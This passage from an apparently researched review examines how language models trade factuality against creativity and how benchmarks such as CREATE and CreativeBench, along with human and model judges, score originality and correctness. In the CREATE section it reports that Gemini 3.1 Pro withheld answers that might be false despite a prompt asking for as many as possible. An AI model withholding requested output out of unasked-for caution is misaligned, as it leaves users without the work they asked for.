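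Schapiro and colleagues tested factual knowledge separately with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The altered models scored 3.13 percentage points lower on average. When the researchers left unchanged the weights that also mattered for MMLU questions, the loss grew by another 0.71 points, even though they were changing only about half as many weights. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning share weights and can't be separated.

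That conclusion may be too strong. The failure could come from how they estimated which weights matter, as they acknowledge. They also chose the settings that did best on the noun test, and gentler settings might have reduced accuracy less. Enlarging the same number of randomly chosen weights would be a useful comparison. If that lowered MMLU scores as much, the loss would come from disturbing the model, not from making it more creative.

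### Asking for a level of accuracy

A model can also avoid errors by including fewer claims. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to write short biographies with a requested level of accuracy, such as 90 percent of the claims being correct. To make the training examples, they had the model write a biography and split it into separate claims. They asked the model whether each claim was true, and used the probability it assigned to "True" as a confidence score. Then they deleted the lowest-scoring claims one by one until the rest met the target, and joined those into a new text.

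Suppose a biography written by a model contains 20 claims, 12 of them correct. Deleting the eight least certain might remove six false claims and two true ones, raising accuracy from 60 to 83 percent. The method works only if the model's confidence is generally lower for false claims than for true ones. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, deleting claims would shorten the biography without making it more accurate.

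Before this training, the model couldn't follow requests for a given level of accuracy. When asked for 90 percent accuracy, it reached that level in 3.8 percent of biographies, compared with 5.5 percent when the prompt didn't mention accuracy. The trained model reached it in 12.6 percent. When asked for complete accuracy, the trained model succeeded in 23.6 percent of biographies, while the untrained model never did. Yet the trained model met a request for 80 percent accuracy less often, in only 18.7 percent of biographies. Since a biography with no errors also meets the lower target, a user who wanted 80 percent accuracy would have done better to ask for 100 percent.

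The trained model included less information as the requested accuracy rose, but at the same accuracy it usually included somewhat more facts than the untrained model. The size of the loss depends on how one measures information. In their introduction, Gong and colleagues describe counting only supported facts, adjusted for length, but their definition of the measure counts all facts, "whether correct or not". By that definition, the biography in the example loses eight facts' worth of information, although six were false.

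Being informative is also different from being creative. A biography shouldn't contain anything invented, so this experiment can't show what a model loses as a storyteller when it becomes more accurate. The experiment is closer to a test of the tradeoff between precision and completeness.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Studies in this area use "trade-off" for three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

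A trade-off often means that changing a setting of one model improves one score and worsens another. He and colleagues found this for temperature in Llama 3-8B, and DoLa may be another case. This kind of trade-off matters most to someone who has already chosen a model and only has to set it up, but each finding applies only to the model, setting and scores tested. In the molecule experiment, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 involved no trade-off, but raising it to 1.5 did. Training can also create a trade-off, as *HARPO* (2026) found with a model rewarded only for avoiding hallucinations.

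Sometimes "trade-off" means a correlation across answers, such as the −0.49 between originality and usefulness. A correlation of that size leaves many exceptions, since originality linearly accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness (0.49² ≈ 0.24). Someone who asks for 20 ideas and keeps the best may well get one that is both original and useful. The correlation also doesn't show that making a particular answer more useful would make it less original.

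Correlations across models can also mislead when the models differ in more than size. A study by He and colleagues found that larger models gave more varied correct answers and also made more errors, and it suggests that greater ability brings both. But it compared only four models, from different generations. Lee and colleagues compared five sizes of model trained on the same text and found that the larger ones made fewer errors. With top-p sampling, the share of names that were errors fell from 64 percent in the smallest model to 33 percent in the largest, while diversity was 0.90 in both.

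In the strongest sense, a trade-off between factuality and creativity is a limit that no model can pass, such as the one Mohsin and colleagues assert. Experiments on a handful of models can't prove such a limit, and a better model or method may get past what looked like one. Lee and colleagues' results include several examples. They trained a model further on Wikipedia sentences with the article's title added, teaching it to predict only the second half of each sentence, where they expected most errors.

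| Model and method | Names not in the Wikipedia article | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, top-p sampling | 52.4% | 0.88 |
| The same, with factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 |
| The same, with extra training and top-p sampling | 31.6% | 0.81 |
| 530 billion parameters, top-p sampling | 33.3% | 0.90 |
| The same, with extra training and top-p sampling | 18.3% | 0.68 |

The amount of diversity lost when errors fall depends on the method. On the small model, the two sampling methods cut errors by ten points but reduced diversity by a third. Extra training cut errors by twice as much and reduced diversity far less. The larger model had fewer errors than the small one and slightly more diversity. Extra training did reduce the larger model's diversity, so there was still a trade-off, but at a lower level of error. Later work, including *REAL Sampling* (2024), tried to improve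 both scores through better sampling alone.

Showing that reducing errors necessarily makes models less creative would require a proof, and the existing theorems concern narrower tasks, such as covering every valid string or guessing facts that appear only once in training. No such limit is known for stories like the one about the sky. A model that can correctly explain why the sky is blue can end a story about a glass giant with that explanation as easily as it can end a dull story with it.

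## How are answers scored that must be both original and correct?

Some tasks need an answer that is both original and correct, such as a non-obvious link between two drugs or a new way to write a program. Researchers usually give such answers little or no credit for originality unless they are correct. This works for known facts and programs, which a grader can check immediately, but not for research ideas, because nobody knows whether an idea is right until someone tries it.

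### True but unobvious connections

CREATE, a benchmark first released in March 2026, tests whether models can find connections between real people, genes or chemicals. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built its 931 questions from Wikidata, a free database of facts. They started with two things that share a feature, such as the racing drivers Sebastian Vettel and Max Verstappen, who both drove for Scuderia Toro Rosso. Then they added a fact about one of them, such as Verstappen's relationship with Kelly Piquet, and asked how Vettel is connected to a partner of Kelly Piquet. This method guarantees that every question has at least one answer. Another question asks for connections between the drug prednisolone and a substance that blocks folic acid. One answer is that prednisolone treats ulcerative colitis, as does methotrexate, which blocks folic acid.

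A model answers with a list of paths, which are chains of facts leading from one end of the question to the other. It is told to give as many different paths as possible, including famous connections and trivia.

A judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, checks every link. If any link in a path is false, the whole path scores zero. Otherwise the path gets the score of its weakest link, from 1 to 5. A link is strong if few other things could replace either end. For example, an actor has fewer stepfathers than co-stars, so a link to a stepfather is stronger. The judge estimates how many replacements are possible at each end and uses the larger estimate. A link scores 5 if that estimate is 10 or less, 4 if below 100, 3 if below 500, 2 if below 5,000, and 1 otherwise.

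Software then measures how much the paths differ. It turns each path into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates the distance x between two lists, which is 0 for identical paths. Wadhwa and colleagues convert this into

½ × (1 − cos(π × (x / 0.7)²)),

or 1 if x is above 0.7. They chose this curve because paths closer than 0.4 were almost always variations on one connection, while paths farther apart than 0.7 had little in common. Two paths from George H. W. Bush to Nancy Reagan that differ only in how they describe his link to Ronald Reagan have an x of 0.13, which the curve turns into 0.003.

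The score for the whole list is the sum, over all paths, of

γ^(i − 1) × quality × distance from the nearest path already counted,

where i is the path's position and γ, called patience, is how willing a user is to keep reading. The software starts with the best path, whose distance counts as 1, and then keeps choosing the path that adds most.

One question asks for connections between the French director Jean-Pierre Jeunet and a nominee for the European Film Award for best animated feature. Suppose a model lists the five paths below and γ is 0.9. The distances are made up, but most of the connections come from models' real answers.

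| Path from Jeunet to a nominated film | Quality | Distance | Patience | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He directed *Micmacs*, whose cast included Yolande Moreau, a voice in *Mia and the Migoo* | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| He directed *Amélie*, whose cast included Mathieu Kassovitz, a voice in *April and the Extraordinary World* | 4 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 2.77 |
| He is a French citizen, like Patrice Leconte, who directed *The Suicide Shop* | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
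| The *Amélie* path again, in slightly different words | 4 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| He directed *The Suicide Shop* (false) | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The total is 7.59, and nearly all of it comes from the first two paths. The path through French citizenship is true and unlike the others, but millions of people are French citizens, so it adds little. Every path must end with a nomination for the award, which has had dozens of nominees, so no path for this question can score 5.

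Real answers are often more repetitive than this one. When asked to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, GPT-5 listed 19 paths. Thirteen started with his university, UCLA, and most of those differed only in the professor they named. The other six started with his Presidential Medal of Freedom and named another recipient.

### What CREATE doesn't penalize or reward

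A false path scores zero, the same as leaving it out, so a model never loses points by adding a guess. GPT-5.5 listed an average of 40.2 well-formed paths per question, and the judge accepted every link in 22.6 of them. Someone using the list for research would have to find and discard the other 17 or so, but the score doesn't reflect that work. Publishing the share of fully true paths next to the score would largely solve this problem.

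The formula also doesn't measure originality in the usual sense. It rewards paths that are strong and different from each other, so a famous marriage can score 5 even if every other model lists it. The 2026 version of *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. The paper's benchmark, KOMBINE, tests for connections that are true, uncommon and far-reaching, and a single false link sets all of a path's scores to zero. In a test of 35 models and 75 people, models found a factual connection 59.0 percent of the time and people 22.1 percent. The people weren't specialists and had to recall facts about randomly paired topics.

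Wadhwa and colleagues measured originality separately. For 300 questions, they took each model's strong and true paths and calculated how far each path was from the nearest one by any other model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were mostly between 0.02 and 0.04, so models largely find the same connections. Telling GPT-5-mini to be creative raised its average only from 0.02 to 0.03. Showing the model its first answer and asking for different ones raised the average to 0.06.

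### How reliable the scores are

To test the judge, one of the researchers checked 346 links by searching the web. The judge rejected 94 percent of the false links and 23 percent of the true ones. Since most links were true, these mistaken rejections made up nearly half of all rejections. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on true and false links, was 85.9 percent.

These errors affect a whole path more than a single link. If the judge wrongly rejects 23 percent of true links, and its errors are independent, a path of three true links passes only 46 percent of the time (0.77³). The real loss is probably smaller, because 56 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's paths passed even though they averaged 3.6 links. But the rule still favors short paths, because each additional true link is another one the judge might wrongly reject.

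The judge is also most likely to make mistakes about obscure people and facts. For example, it rejected a link between the musicians Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann because it could not identify a musician called Rick McPhail. This is a serious flaw in a creativity test, since obscure connections are often original. A judge that could search the web would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Two of the researchers also rated the overall creativity of models' answers to 105 questions. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the CREATE score, so the score accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the ratings. Most of the automatic measures that Tutone and colleagues tested on stories did worse. But the rating guidelines were mainly about how widely the paths ranged, and they favored well-known people and things over obscure ones. So the correlation is some evidence that the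 formula measures variety, but weaker evidence that it measures originality.

Scoring links and distances separately makes the results more consistent. When three judges scored the same answers, their agreement on the CREATE score was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 when they rated each answer's creativity from 1 to 5. Part of this difference arises because the number of paths and the distances between them don't depend on the judge.

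### Stricter truth requirements and cautious models

Wadhwa and colleagues also varied what share of a path's links had to be true for the path to count. At a cutoff of 0.5, more than half must be true, so a path with two true links out of three counts, but at 0.7 it doesn't. Scores fell most between these two cutoffs because many paths have only two or three links.

The table shows scores with γ at 0.9, first counting every well-formed path and then only fully true ones.

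| Model | All paths | Fully true paths | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.30 | 13.41 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.70 | 10.41 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.92 | 9.05 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (highest effort) | 15.12 | 10.01 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.89 | 8.73 | 37% |

Some drop in scores was certain, because a stricter cutoff can only remove paths, and removing paths can't raise the best possible score. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the drop as a trade-off between factuality and utility, but the experiment does show how much each model's score depends on false links. The open model gpt-oss-120b scores higher than Claude Opus 4.7 when false links count, but lower when they don't.

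Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly partly because it tended to leave out answers that might be false, even though the prompt asked for as many paths as possible. It averaged only 4.6 fully true paths per question. Wadhwa and colleagues call it the worst performer, but their full results show lower scores for several smaller models, including a score of 5.30 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution doesn't seem to have made its answers especially accurate, though the model might have done better on a test that penalized false paths. When false paths stopped counting, its score fell by 37 percent, more than either Claude model's. If caution had made its answers more accurate, its score should have fallen less than the others'. Claude Opus 4.7 also listed few paths, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute to its not thinking long enough about the questions.

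With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 7.03 to 10.16, but gpt-oss-120b's stayed at about 9. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Other ways to combine the two qualities

CREATE's formula is based on one from NoveltyBench, a 2025 test in which a model answers the same open-ended prompt several times. NoveltyBench treats two answers as either the same or different, so a repeated answer adds nothing. It also divides the total by the sum of the patience weights to get an average. Suppose a model gives two different answers worth 4 points each, with γ at 0.9. The total is 7.6 and the average is 4.0. If the model adds a third different answer worth only 1 point, the total rises to 8.41 and the average falls to 3.1. An average works well if every model gives the same number of answers, but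 in CREATE it would lower a model's score for listing more true connections.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar et al., 2025) scores a text by the harmonic mean of its originality and quality. Originality is the share of the text's word sequences that don't appear in the model's training data, and quality is a score for how well the text does its task. The harmonic mean, which researchers also use to combine precision and recall, is low if either number is low. The table compares it with an ordinary average and a product for four hypothetical answers.

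| Answer | Quality | Originality | Average | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but ordinary | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Half right, fairly original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mostly wrong, very original | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Entirely wrong, very original | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The average ranks the mostly wrong answer above the half-right one, which is hard to defend for any task that requires truth. The harmonic mean avoids that but puts the half-right answer first, because it rewards balance. That ranking may be reasonable for poems, where quality is a matter of degree. For a factual question, most users would prefer the correct but ordinary answer, which the product puts first. Under CREATE's rule, every answer except the fully correct one would get zero.

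In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) score each output as pass or fail. In one of their tasks, a model trains on examples from an invented family tree, each naming two siblings and their parent, and then has to produce new examples. An output counts if it is coherent, meaning that the two really are siblings with that parent, and if it isn't in the training data. Repeats count once. If 70 of a model's 100 outputs are coherent, 40 of those are new and 10 of the 40 are repeats, the score is 0.30. Because the researchers built the tree, software can check every output without a judge. But all new examples count equally, so the score doesn't measure how original each one is.

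Schapiro and colleagues give graded scores in their 2025 version of this kind of task. Their models learn an invented network whose links are labeled with letters, then have to find a path between two points that uses certain letters and avoids others. A path that breaks a rule scores zero. Any other path's score is its usefulness multiplied by its novelty. Usefulness increases with the number of rules, and novelty increases with the path's length and the rarity of its letters.

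Schapiro and colleagues tested models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters and found that novelty fell as they added rules. They suggest that this reflects a basic trade-off that may also affect much larger models, which is a large extrapolation from such small ones. Each extra rule removes some of the paths a model could have taken, including novel ones, so part of the decline may come from the task itself.

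### Programs that are new and work

Programs are easier to grade because software can run them. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) introduced 1,859 programming problems of two kinds. For 1,308 of them, a model merged working programs from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms, then wrote a problem that the merged program solves. For the other 551, one model solved a problem and another banned a technique used in the solution, and they repeated this until the solver failed. NeoCoder bans techniques in a similar way.

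The creativity score is quality times novelty, averaged over all problems. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty measures how far the program's logic and text differ from those of the solution written without any bans or, for a merged program, from those of the programs that went into it. A program therefore scores well only if it is both correct and substantially different from the programs it is compared with.

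On a sample of solutions, the scores correlated with human experts' rankings of creativity at 0.78. However, three experts checked 300 of the test problems and found that about 11 percent had faults, such as tests that didn't match the problem, so some correct programs may have failed.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models passed more tests, but their programs were no more novel and sometimes less so. Their creativity scores rose mainly because more of their programs worked. Wang and colleagues call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models stick more closely to common solutions.

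The published averages don't support a general rule that working programs are less novel than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed 36.4 percent of the merged problems, with an average novelty of 1.64 and a creativity score of 0.509. Failed programs add nothing to the creativity score, so the average novelty of the successful ones must be 0.509 / 0.364, or about 1.40, which is below the average for all its programs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives 1.82, compared with 1.56 for all its programs. On the problems with banned techniques, Gemini's successful programs were more novel than its overall average, while Qwen's were less novel.

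### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

A grader can't test a research idea in a few seconds, so in most studies experts or judges have rated the written proposal instead. In a 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had researchers review ideas from experts in language technology and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel, without knowing which ideas were the model's.

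Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea within topics the researcher knew. The model had produced 24 of the ideas and experts had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

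| Score | Expert ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped significantly more than the experts' on all four scores. They also ended up lower on all four, but that final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. When each review counts separately, the model's ideas score significantly lower on everything in the table except novelty. Counting by idea is safer, though, because several reviewers scored each paper and their reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

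The ratings given before the experiments mostly predicted the later ratings poorly. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterward. The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because an idea doesn't become less new when an experiment fails. The second group of reviewers may have known of more earlier work, or disappointing results may have lowered their other ratings too.

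Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting if it brought significant improvements. After the experiments, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

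Some of the model's proposals were also impractical. Six called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, whom the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. A planned study with native speakers was a main reason one of these ideas had scored high on excitement. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the overall result.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study doesn't show how ideas from late-2026 models or ideas in biology would do. It is stronger evidence about graders, because even experts in the field couldn't tell from a proposal how well the idea would turn out.

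### What a grader can check in advance

A grader needs to treat a hypothesis differently from a claim of fact. Under CREATE's rule, a newly proposed link between a gene and a disease would score zero for lack of evidence, even though scientists are looking for new links. But CREATE also instructs its judge to accept plausible links that it can't verify, so a conjecture can pass as a fact.

Suppose a user asks why octopuses change color, and a model suggests that they do it partly to control their temperature, since dark skin absorbs more sunlight. The grader can start by checking the premises. Dark surfaces do absorb more light, and octopuses can't produce enough heat to keep their bodies much warmer than the water. If the model claimed that octopuses are warm-blooded, its factuality score should fall, however original the idea.

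The grader can look up every citation to confirm that the study exists and that it found what the model says it found. "Octopuses may darken to warm up" is honest speculation, but without "may" the sentence presents a guess as knowledge, and the grader should mark it as an unsupported claim even if later research confirms it.

The grader can also ask whether any result would count against the idea. If octopuses darken to warm up, they should be darker in cold water than in warm water under the same light and against the same background, and an experiment could find that they aren't. No experiment could contradict the claim that octopuses change color "in response to their needs", so it shouldn't earn credit as a hypothesis.

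The study by Si and colleagues suggests further questions for a rubric, such as whether the plan compares its method with the best existing one and whether anyone could afford to carry it out. Reviewers could have answered these questions from many of the proposals but rarely raised them. Asking reviewers these questions directly might make early ratings better predictors, though nobody seems to have tested this with the same ideas.

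Originality is harder to establish in advance than correctness. A search can show that someone has already proposed an idea, but finding nothing doesn't prove the idea is new, especially if earlier researchers used different terms, so the grader should record where they searched.

None of these checks shows whether octopuses darken to warm up, how large the effect is or whether knowing about it would be useful. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict such outcomes from the results of past research, which could help researchers choose what to try first. But the predictions would still need testing, and a model trained on past work may be least reliable for the most unusual ideas. Until someone runs the experiment, the grader can score the premises and citations for factuality and mark the hypothesis "unknown", the label Liu and colleagues use for claims nobody can settle.

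## Do graders overlook errors in writing they like?

People overlook errors in writing they like, at least when it sounds confident. Language models used as judges may too, but the evidence is weaker because experiments have mostly recorded how much an error lowers the overall score, not whether the judge noticed it. Grading each quality separately seems to help, though appealing prose may still influence the grade for accuracy.

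### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when people rated someone on supposedly different qualities, the ratings were suspiciously alike. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence may well help someone lead, but it is hard to see why it should go with a good physique. Eight judges also rated the cadets' general ability as officers and their flying ability, and those ratings had an average correlation of 0.67.

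Psychologists call this the halo effect. A rater's general impression, good or bad, pulls their ratings of separate qualities toward it. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) describes a weak and a strong version, taken from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the weak version, the impression only fills gaps in what the rater knows. For example, a parent who doesn't know why the sky is blue may assume that the glass giant story is accurate because it is well told. In the strong version, the impression changes a judgment that the rater had enough information to make independently. For example, a physicist might enjoy the story so much that she gives it a high mark for accuracy.

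The two versions need different remedies, because a reference answer should help the parent but may not help the physicist. According to Nisbett and Wilson, only an experiment can demonstrate the strong version. Such an experiment could give graders the same claims in appealing and unappealing prose and compare the accuracy scores they assign.

### Separating halo from real correlation

Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the 1970s on ratings and found four ways of measuring halo. The simplest is Thorndike's method of correlating the ratings for different qualities. Other researchers looked for a single factor behind all the ratings, measured how little one rater's scores for one person varied, or tested whether particular raters favored particular people on every quality.

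High correlations don't prove that there is a halo, because good qualities often do go together. A student who reads a lot may have both a larger vocabulary and better arguments. Researchers therefore try to remove the real correlation first and measure what is left. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, does this for essay grades with a statistical model known as many-facet Rasch measurement:

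log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives an essay level k on a criterion. θ is the essay's overall quality, α is the judge's severity, and δ is the criterion's difficulty. Each judge graded each essay several times, and ρ allows for differences between those rounds. τₖ is how hard it is to get from level k−1 to level k.

The fitted model gives an expected score for every combination of judge, essay and criterion. A residual is the actual score minus the expected one. For example, if a judge's expected scores for an essay are 120 for grammar and 100 for argument, and the judge gives 140 and 120, both residuals are +20. If the judge's grammar and argument residuals consistently rise and fall together across essays, something other than the essays' overall quality is affecting both, and halo is the likely cause. There is no sign of halo if the residuals are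 unrelated. Sunkavalli's measure is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

In Sunkavalli's study, the correction lowered the judges' average correlations from between 0.48 and 0.79 to between 0.15 and 0.49. The correction is imperfect because its statistical model allows for only one general quality. If essays with good grammar also tend to be well organized, over and above their general quality, even a perfectly careful judge will seem to show a halo effect.

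### What human readers miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how online crowdworkers graded answers by language models. One group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Some of the answers had been written for a different prompt. Workers were told to mark factual errors regardless of what the prompt asked for, so they should have marked them about as often in these answers as in the same models' other answers. Instead, they marked both factual errors and self-contradictions more often in the mismatched answers. The workers seem to have judged answers less accurate when they didn't address the prompt.

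In another experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for factual errors. The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

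This is good evidence that tone affects how many errors people find, but it is less clear that liking the text was the cause. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, so readers tended to prefer assertive answers, but they may have trusted a confident writer more whether or not they enjoyed the prose. Readers also tended to rate complicated wording higher, yet it had no significant effect on the number of factual errors they reported. The comparison also depends on the researchers' own marks, which they admit are not strictly unbiased.

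In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think that letting users verify answers may restore some skepticism. However, trust alone doesn't show that people overlook errors, because someone who found a fluent chatbot with errors as credible as a curt, accurate one might have noticed the errors and let the fluency make up for them.

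People can also stay satisfied with a chatbot that makes errors. In *Can you imagine?*, an online experiment by Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), hallucinations did less damage to customers' satisfaction if the chatbot seemed more human. But not every agreeable quality makes people less careful. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that they were less susceptible to the AI's hallucinations when it was polite.

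### How much an error costs with a judge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, came close to testing whether language-model judges overlook errors in writing they like. They changed one model's answers to a popular set of test prompts in four ways. In one version, they altered an important fact in each answer by hand, for example by turning a claim that something always happens into one that it never does. For the other three, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers and was told not to change or remove any facts. A judge compared every answer with one by an older version of GPT-4, and the researchers calculated how much each change lowered the model's score.

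| Change to the answers | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge's penalty for sarcasm was seven times its penalty for a serious error, which is odd for a test of helpful answers. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. The experiment also recorded only the overall score, so it doesn't show whether the judge missed the false fact or detected it and gave it little weight. Asking the judge to list the errors it found would have shown which.

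Feuer and colleagues also had four judges score answers overall and on five criteria. On average, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. They conclude that judges implicitly give style the most weight. But the result could also be a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an answer shapes its style score. Each judge gave all its scores in one reply, and correlations can't show the direction of influence. All these judges date from 2023 and 2024.

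### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit covers newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays from Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on the exam's five official criteria. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data to prevent choosing a favorable analysis afterward. One hypothesis was that model judges show more halo than trained human raters.

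The Brazilian essays each had one set of human scores and no record of who gave them, so Sunkavalli measured human halo on two sets of English essays that two trained raters had each graded. Judges' halo averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with a pooled human figure of 0.15 on the English ones. The difference was just over the 0.10 that the plan required for the hypothesis to pass.

But the judges and the human raters had graded different essays in different languages with different rubrics. To remove these differences, Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges grade the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. When Sunkavalli then fitted the statistical model to both groups together, the result reversed.

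| Comparison | Judges' halo | Human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7; 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo rose because of the calibration, the set of scores from which the model estimates each essay's quality, and not because they regraded anything. Suppose one rater likes an essay so much that she gives it 6 points too many on every trait, and nobody else does. With two raters, a simple average raises the essay's estimated quality by 3 points, which leaves 3 unexplained points, the residual, on each of her trait scores. With thirteen raters, the estimate rises by only about half a point, which leaves about 5.5. Her residuals on different traits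 then move together much more strongly, although her scores are the same. Sunkavalli's model is more complicated than an average, but this probably explains a large part of the rise when eleven judges joined the two people.

The new calibration may in turn be unfair to human raters. If they see a merit in an essay that all the judges miss, the model will treat their higher scores as halo, because judges make up most of the panel. This could easily happen. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human raters on seven collections of essays, chatbot replies and other texts graded on a scale. In every collection, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters.

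Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the reversal came from an extra check, which was made after the original result was known and might not have been made if the hypothesis had failed. The differences among judges are easier to interpret, because all twelve graded the same Brazilian essays under one calibration. The choice of judge matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a halo of 0.15 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had 0.49.

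These figures don't measure whether judges miss false statements, since the audit didn't plant or count errors. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. A judge that first worked through an essay in writing might show a stronger or weaker halo effect.

### How the rubric's wording affects the verdict

The wording of a grading criterion may also distort a score, as a grader's impression of the text can. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the criterion's wording alone, without the answer. Its predictions were better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 on a scale where guessing would score about 0.5.

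Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because most answers will fail a criterion that demands the exact starting dose of a drug and most will pass one that asks for a polite tone. Bagaria and colleagues recognized this problem and ran two further tests. In one, they wrote a pair of answers for each of about 500 medical conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 percent of pairs. In the other, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's.

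If a judge gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite, the criterion has little effect on the verdict. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria, so some pairs may not have been real opposites, despite a manual check. Bagaria and colleagues say they haven't established what causes the pattern.

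Sunkavalli has more direct evidence that wording matters, from a test that paraphrased the rubric but kept the same essays and judges. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the eleven judges from most lenient to most severe. The correlation between the two orders was 0.89, which corresponds to about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switching places. For the English rubric, the correlation was 0.56, or about 12 pairs. A judge chosen for its leniency under one version of a rubric may be less lenient after a light edit.

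### Repeating and calibrating the grades

Averaging a judge's repeated scores for the same text does little to reduce bias. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two readings were enough to make a judge's scores consistent. Averaging more readings made the scores steadier but no closer to human scores. If a judge scores the glass giant too high, it will probably do so every time.

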